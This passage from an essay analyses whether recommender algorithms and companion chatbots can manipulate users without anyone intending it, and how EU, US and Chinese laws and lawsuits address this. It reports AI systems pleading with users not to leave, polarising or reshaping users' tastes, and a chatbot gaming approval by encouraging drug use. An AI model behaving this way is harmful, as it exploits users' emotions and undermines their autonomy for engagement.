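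Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. On this view, they have only attempted manipulation, because a target who notices an influence can take it into account like any other. But Janice cancelled the trip, so it is hard to see how her father failed. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must stay hidden, a victim who notices it by luck is no longer being manipulated. Governments might then focus on teaching people to spot manipulation when they should be stopping manipulators.

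Companion apps can be as open as Janice's father. "Please don't leave, I need you!" hides very little, but people in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues rated pleas of this kind as more manipulative than a neutral reply. In another of Klenk's examples, what someone wants begins to change. Zaire works in online marketing and knows why adverts for baby products follow her around as she approaches 30. She had no plans for children and does her best to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts anyway. If the adverts have manipulated Zaire, understanding how a feed works does not guarantee protection against manipulation.

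### Influence that is there because it works

If manipulation requires neither intention nor secrecy, perhaps we can identify it by its effects alone. The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson consider this idea in *Manipulative Machines* (2022) and restate their answer in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that people will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of all political persuasions far-right videos calling for insurrection and adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos, others find them repulsive but cannot look away, and both groups click on the adverts. The engineer expected none of this, but it is still tempting to say that something has manipulated at least the second group.

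A definition of manipulation based only on effects covers too much. If any influence that bypassed rational decision-making counted, the algorithm would have manipulated its users, but a streak of mud would also have manipulated a superstitious woman it misled. In another example, Daniel has been sober for three months after leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and a desire to get drunk overwhelms him. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning as thoroughly as any advert could, but has not manipulated him.

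Pepp and colleagues therefore propose two conditions. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if

1. it tends to influence people's behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
2. this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

The stranger's face fails the second condition, because its effect on Daniel has nothing to do with why it looks as it does. The Instagram algorithm meets the condition, since it shows propaganda partly because propaganda gets people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

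Biologists explain many traits this way. Some orchids look like female insects, and males that try to mate with the flowers spread their pollen. The flowers look like this because earlier flowers that fooled more insects left more offspring. A pebble might also fool an insect, but that would not explain the pebble's shape.

Training and testing can shape software as natural selection shaped the orchid. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), also by Klenk, describes automated tests that compare two versions of a website and install whichever does better. A designer who only wanted a good website can end up with one that exploits its visitors. The tests installed the exploitative design because it worked on people, although nobody chose it for that reason.

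### Two recommenders and a goodbye

In the earlier two-evening example, a recommender trained on both evenings shows pranks to the first user only because they strengthen that user's taste for pranks. This satisfies the second condition even if the recommender is just a table of scores and the company doesn't suspect that this is happening.

Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition often gives the same result as formal tests of intention, but it depends only on how the behaviour arose. Suppose a recommender learned to polarise its users and keeps behaving the same way towards people it cannot polarise any further. A test that looks for adaptation would suggest that it does not aim to polarise them. The behaviour would still satisfy the explanatory condition, because polarising people explains how the behaviour arose.

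The first condition is harder to apply. A taste acquired through repetition does not seem to be a response to reasons, but people also come to like olives and opera this way. Someone who learns to love documentaries by watching good ones may be responding to both their quality and their familiarity. Pepp and colleagues' second condition handles the cases of the mud and the stranger, but it does not help us decide what bypasses reason.

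The second user in the two-evening example would watch pranks for slightly longer than the documentary tonight, so a myopic recommender would show pranks even if nobody's tastes ever changed. The user's growing taste for pranks may be harmful, but it doesn't help explain why the recommender showed them, just as the stranger's effect on Daniel doesn't help explain what the stranger did. On this account, the change in taste is not manipulation, although getting the user to watch pranks tonight could be if they hold the user's attention by bypassing the user's judgement.

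How the company chooses between versions can change this verdict. If it tests ten myopic recommenders for three months and keeps the one with the most viewing, the winner may have won because it changed people's tastes. If so, the shift is part of the reason the company uses that recommender, even though the recommender's own training never rewarded the shift.

Suppose a companion app answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" only because characters in its training text talk like that. The app is not manipulating users, because the line's effect on them does not explain why the app produces it. But some people wrote or spoke such lines because pleading had worked for them before. The line's effect on people is therefore part of why it was in the training text, and so indirectly part of why the app produces it.

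It is unclear whether behavior copied from others should count as manipulation. A parrot that has picked up "don't go" from its owner seems only to be repeating a sound. If it says the words more and more because visitors then stay and feed it, the case for calling it manipulation is stronger.

An app can also combine imitation and selection. In Chai's 2023 system, the language model could generate a plea as a candidate reply because it was imitating novels, and the scoring model could then select it because users tend to answer pleas. The second condition would then apply to what the app sends, even though nobody trained the language model to plead.

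The table applies the accounts to these three cases.

| Account | Taste change that training selected | Taste change as a by-product of a myopic system | Goodbye copied from human dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnhill | If the new taste is faulty and bad for the user | If the new taste is faulty and bad for the user | If it causes unwarranted guilt that is bad for the user |
| Manne | Only if someone at the company had a hidden motive | Only if someone at the company had a hidden motive | Only if someone at the company had a hidden motive |
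| Klenk, with a function in place of an aim | Yes | No, though the recommendation itself may be | Probably not |
| Susser and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Pepp and colleagues | Yes, if it bypasses reason | No, unless the company selected for it | Only if an inherited explanation counts |

### Toddlers, thrillers and teachers

People call small children manipulative before they are old enough to form complicated plans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a theory of manipulation should not rule this out. A toddler whose tantrums bring sweets will keep throwing them because they work, which is what the second condition requires. This example weighs against the objection to Pepp and colleagues that selection is not agency, and that training, like natural selection, may be unable to produce a manipulator because it has no wishes.

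The comparison is limited, because parents can reason with a child and will one day hold the child responsible. According to the encyclopedia, Pepp and colleagues think technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do. In their own summary, they make the stronger claim that algorithms "really can manipulate people". The looser sense may be enough for most purposes, since it still distinguishes the propaganda feed from the streak of mud.

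A more serious objection is that the two conditions may apply to practices few people would condemn. Thriller writers end chapters on cliffhangers because cliffhangers keep people reading past their bedtime, and publishers look for more books like the ones that sold. A teacher who notices that jokes hold the class's attention tells more jokes. Cliffhangers and jokes both influence people by means other than reasons, and both are used because they are effective.

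One could call thrillers manipulative and still deny that anything is wrong with them. Playing on an audience's emotions in a drama seems entirely innocent, as do feints in sport, partly because people know what to expect. Some users of a video service could likewise say they knew what to expect from an evening of prank videos. It is less plausible that they agreed to a change in what they will want next year.

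The teacher's jokes are different because they support teaching, which works through reasons. A good teacher would drop a joke that amused the class but didn't help them understand, so the jokes that remain are kept partly because they help. Training on watch time has no such check, since a video that teaches people nothing scores as well as any other that they watch for as long. This reply brings Pepp and colleagues' account closer to Klenk's, because it depends on whether people's reasons play any part in how the influence is selected.

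Calling machines manipulators could also excuse the people who make them. Pepp and colleagues say that the manipulator in their example is the algorithm and not the engineer, but they still conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems, much as the owner of a dangerous dog has to keep the gate shut. A company may still find it convenient to blame its algorithm in public. But the view that only people can manipulate offers an excuse at least as convenient, because a company whose emails show no intent to manipulate can then say that no manipulation took place.

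### Whether guidance and manipulation can be separated

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between manipulating people and giving them good advice. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he traces the ordinary idea of manipulation to intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we feel that the press came from Bob's will and that the other person was only his instrument. This intuition treats a person's will as uncaused. But desires always have causes, including biology and circumstances, and the better a system can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask which of their choices are really their own. Byrnes also suspects that people tend to choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence.

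Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation that a future AI system with human-like motivations could follow, and finds problems with every candidate. Penalising the system for changing what people want would discourage it from telling them true and useful facts, since facts also change what people want. The system could instead compare its influence with the conclusions people would reach on their own after unlimited reflection, but Byrnes has no idea how to train a system to care about that.

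A third proposal, close to the idea behind Pepp and colleagues' second condition, is that the system should provide information without optimising for what the listener ends up wanting. Byrnes sees a lot in its favour but rejects it, because nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where people are confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. This means optimising for what they will believe, and beliefs are closely linked to desires. Such optimisation is part of what makes a teacher good, so the good teacher is more than an awkward exception to the proposal.

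The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose recent book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks manipulation has no strict definition and shades gradually into other kinds of influence. This view still allows for clear cases on both sides. We can say that a chatbot manipulates a recovering addict when it endorses a small dose to keep him coming back, even if we are unsure whether one that only flatters him does.

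This answers the doubt about whether "manipulation" has a meaning, but it doesn't solve Byrnes's engineering problem. A system under pressure to influence people will tend to find the kinds of influence that a vague definition fails to exclude. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did this on a small scale when it learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that a filter had missed.

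### Whether harm or lost autonomy is enough

Some philosophers think we can judge an influence without first deciding whether it is manipulation. *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (Gibert 2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right. This view requires such a right in every case of wrongful manipulation, and it is not obvious which right a gradual change of taste would infringe. Barnhill suggests, more practically, that we identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether it is a problem. For the video service, we might ask whether users are worse off and whether they are still running their own lives.

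Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, gives both welfare and autonomy as grounds for objecting to manipulation. Manipulated choices may promote the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's. If welfare is all that matters, a norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb based on the idea that people know what is in their own interest. That idea is less helpful when the influence changes what people want, because their views about what is good for them may differ before and after.

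Harm also cannot be the whole objection, because manipulating people for their own good still seems to need a justification. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man manipulates a woman to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. He may have done the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find another way.

Autonomy seems a more natural basis for objecting to preference shifts. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The few good documentaries are still in the video service's library, but the user's desire to watch them has changed. Sarah Buss replies that much valuable human contact, including courtship, involves manipulation, and that manipulated people still make their own choices. The user did choose every prank. To say that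 the user has lost autonomy, we would need to know how wants must arise to be a person's own, and Byrnes's doubt applies to that question too.

The concept of manipulation is most useful for shifts that training has selected. Klenk defends it in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* because it shows what very different practices have in common, so people don't have to judge every case from scratch. For example, a polarising recommender and an automated website test both keep an influence because it affects people, whether or not they have reason to respond to it. Recognising this helps identify the remedy, which is for the company to change what it rewards or how it chooses between versions, because banning one tactic leaves the pressure to find another.

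Calling a preference shift manipulation adds little when the shift is a by-product of a myopic system. A user whose taste for prank videos grew by accident may be as badly off as one who was manipulated, and the company may have as strong a duty to do something about it. But the case for acting then rests on harm or lost autonomy. The system has no reward for changing tastes that the company could remove, so the company would have to change what people see, for instance by showing the same kind of video less often.

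## What the law looks for

Laws on manipulative technology differ in what a regulator has to prove. Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator has to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, but not that anyone meant to manipulate users. Instead of addressing manipulation, many other laws require companies to assess risks, offer an off switch or remind users that they are talking to a machine.

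### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. To show a breach, an enforcer must prove four things:

1. Someone placed the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
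4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

"Purposefully manipulative" sounds like a test of intent, while "the objective, or the effect" suggests that effects are enough. The phrases are compatible because the first describes the technique and the second describes its result. On a literal reading, a company breaks the law if it deliberately uses a manipulative technique that distorts people's behaviour, even if it hoped for a milder result. It would not break the law, however, if its system had learned the technique on its own.

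The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* take a broader view. The Commission, the EU's executive, counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choices. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples, and here the Commission cites the 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues on definitions of manipulation. A system may also learn to game human feedback, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' approval did. The objective can also be one of the system's own "implicit objectives", which nobody programmed.

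On this reading, it doesn't matter whether a companion app learned to plead with users by training on engagement data or on novels, though it does matter on Pepp and colleagues' account.

The ban has an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. In the Commission's nearest example, which concerns deception, a chatbot that makes up facts may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if nobody intends or uses it for sensitive purposes such as health advice. The influence of a myopic recommender that changes users' tastes as a by-product looks incidental too. Its provider could still lose the exception by never checking for harm, so in practice the exception works much like a test of reasonable care.

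Courts may not accept all of this. The Commission says its guidelines are non-binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. A company could argue that courts must give the word "purposefully" some effect. It could also quote the Commission's view that enforcers should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

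### A video feed and a companion app

Suppose a regulator investigates the hypothetical video service, which trained its recommender on six months of watch time and gave a user a taste for pranks. The regulator could argue that the recommender objectively aims to change tastes, because its training rewarded it for doing so. The service would reply that it only recommends what people like. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives "personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and user preferences" as an example of lawful persuasion. That example fits best when the preferences existed before the recommendations.

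A regulator would find it harder to show that the service had impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Someone who has come to like pranks knows what a prank video is. The regulator's best argument rests on the European Commission's view that an informed decision requires some understanding of how the system may affect one's own behaviour. Few people know that what they watch now is shaping what they will want next year. The regulator would still have to show that the user would otherwise have chosen differently, which requires choosing a baseline for comparison.

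The case would probably fail on harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds, and neither a preference for pranks over documentaries nor a more extreme political opinion obviously fits any of them. The ban may therefore also miss the simulated recommender that polarised its users. A feed that kept vulnerable people up night after night would be a stronger case, since the Commission mentions anxiety, depression and insomnia as possible results of addictive design.

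Companion apps are more exposed to the ban. One of the Commission's examples is an app that imitates human emotions and makes its users dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. Even an open plea such as "Please don't leave" could be prohibited, because the ban covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. But a regulator could not build a case on the farewell experiments alone, because a delay of a minute or so is hardly significant harm. It would need evidence of how such pleas affect attached users over months.

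The law would apply most easily to the approval-trained therapy chatbot that planned to encourage a user's drug use. It closely resembles another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot that pushes people into dangerous exercise although its provider wanted to make them healthier. The fact that such a chatbot can treat nearly all its users well would help the provider little, because enforcers normally consider the average person in the affected group but can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

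A companion provision, Article 5(1)(b), bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Under it, an enforcer does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, which makes it easier to protect children. Loneliness does not count as such a situation because anyone can be lonely, so a lonely adult has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

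### TikTok and the duty to assess risks

Complying with other laws, including the Digital Services Act, can help a company show that it has respected these bans, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed at both. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and its parental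 controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission's provisional view was that TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

To confirm the finding, the Commission would have to show that TikTok's assessment and precautions fell short. It would not have to prove that the company wanted compulsive users or that its recommender had learned to create them. An approach like this can cover myopic recommenders and changes that nobody planned.

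The remedy could backfire, as the sleep-reminder campaign on a Chinese video platform did. TikTok would have to make sure its breaks did not become another source of data on what keeps people watching.

The finding was preliminary, and the evidence the Commission cited concerns how much people use the app, and when. It would not reveal a change in someone who watches for the same half hour every evening but has gradually come to want different videos. The duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which leaves out most companion apps.

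### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has since proposed the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026, and the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November, which would both deal with addictive design more directly. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on them and may change them. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

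The Digital Fairness Act would require services to let adults switch off addictive features. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these features as "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". On that description, an enforcer could show either that the company meant to encourage compulsive use or that it should have expected to, and would not have to show that anyone had become addicted.

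The features include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks (rewards for using a service every day) and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). These interactions include those with systems that simulate a relationship to encourage people to keep interacting, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report based on accounts of a leaked draft. The draft would therefore have applied to companion apps for adults. It is less clear what such an app would still offer once the user had switched the simulated relationship off.

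Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in instead.

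An off switch is a particularly weak remedy when a system changes what users want, because the people whose wants have changed most may be the least likely to use it. Turning off autoplay also doesn't change the score the company uses to train its recommender.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The last point raises the same problem as the thriller writer's cliffhanger, and it would be a serious objection to a ban. It is a weaker objection to an off switch, because people can want autoplay off without having a diagnosis.

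Article 10 of the proposal may matter more for companion apps that press users to stay. It would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The ban would depend on an interface's likely effect, without the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

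Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Pressing someone to stay in a chat could therefore distort an economic decision even if the person never pays. The proposal also blacklists ten practices, including repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A companion chatbot that says "You're leaving already?" once would not qualify, but one that pleads again after a second goodbye might. Companies would probably reply that a chatbot's words are not part of its interface. They might also point to the off switch, which Domínguez de Olazábal wants the final text to rule out as a defence against charges of manipulation.

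### The KIDS Act

The KIDS Act deals with chatbots directly, but only to protect minors. At its launch, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv reported in *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Article 14 would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring those risks afterwards. A social network, video service or game with a built-in chatbot could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use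 it.

This too is an effect test, and it requires predicting harm that may take months to appear. A regulator would not need to find out why a companion chatbot pleads when a user says goodbye, but it would need to define when attachment becomes dependence. Roeingh suggests that a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves is in the grey area, and adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

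Roeingh also criticises the article for not expressly addressing how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. A company could presumably keep rewarding its model for long conversations, as long as the resulting behaviour did not seem likely to create dependence.

Under the proposal, chatbots could not by default use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations. This would remove one kind of cue that the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues used to single out users, but they could still use cues within a single conversation. Memory can also protect children. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before. The proposal makes an exception where safety requires it.

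### Companion laws in the United States and China

The first American laws on companion apps mostly require warnings. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. Operators must suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors, and people injured by a violation of the California law can sue.

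An enforcer can check these duties without asking what anyone intended, but a company can fulfil all of them while its app shows pleading messages to every user who tries to leave. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging people to use the app more, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, comes much closer to the behaviour in the farewell study. For minors, it targets "manipulative engagement techniques", which include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation. An enforcer could identify such replies by reading them. The wording fits "Please don't leave, I need you!" better than the calmer fear-of-missing-out line, which delayed people most.

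China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services in December 2025. One clause bars providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. This resembles an intent test, and a company could answer that its goal was engagement and that dependence was only a side effect. Another clause requires providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out, let users leave without obstruction, and stop promptly when a user asks to exit. This clause protects adults too, and because it depends only on what the app does, it would cover most of the tactics in the audit whatever caused them.

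The table compares the European laws and proposals with the American and Chinese rules.

| Law or proposal | What an enforcer must show | Would probably reach | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision and likely significant harm | A therapy chatbot that encourages drug use | A feed that changes tastes without serious harm |
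| Digital Services Act | Poor assessment or reduction of risks | The largest feeds, including myopic ones | Most companion apps |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | A missing off switch, or an interface likely to manipulate | Companion apps that press adults repeatedly | The training score behind a feed |
| KIDS Act (proposal), Article 14 | A simulated relationship likely to create dependence | Companions and general chatbots open to minors | Anything that affects only adults |
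| New York and California | Missing notices or safety procedures | Apps without them | Manipulative farewells |
| Washington, House Bill 2225 | Manipulative engagement techniques used on minors | Guilt and distress at goodbye | Perhaps calmer hooks |
| China (2025 draft) | A forbidden design goal or an obstructed exit | Companions that plead with users to stay | Recommenders |

### Lawsuits against companion makers

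People who have already been harmed can also sue under older rules on negligence and defective products, as K.G.M. did over Instagram and YouTube. The best-known case about a companion app is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.ai, and his mother sued the company and Google.

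In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. Their lawyers first accused OpenAI of reckless indifference, but in October they changed the accusation to intentional misconduct, alleging that the company had weakened its self-harm safeguards to keep users engaged.

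A claim for defective design does not depend on proof of intention, though such proof could increase the damages in such a case. The family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. A chatbot that learned its manner from novels could be as defective as one trained to bring users back. But product liability requires an injury that courts recognise, and a user whose wants have merely changed would struggle to show one.
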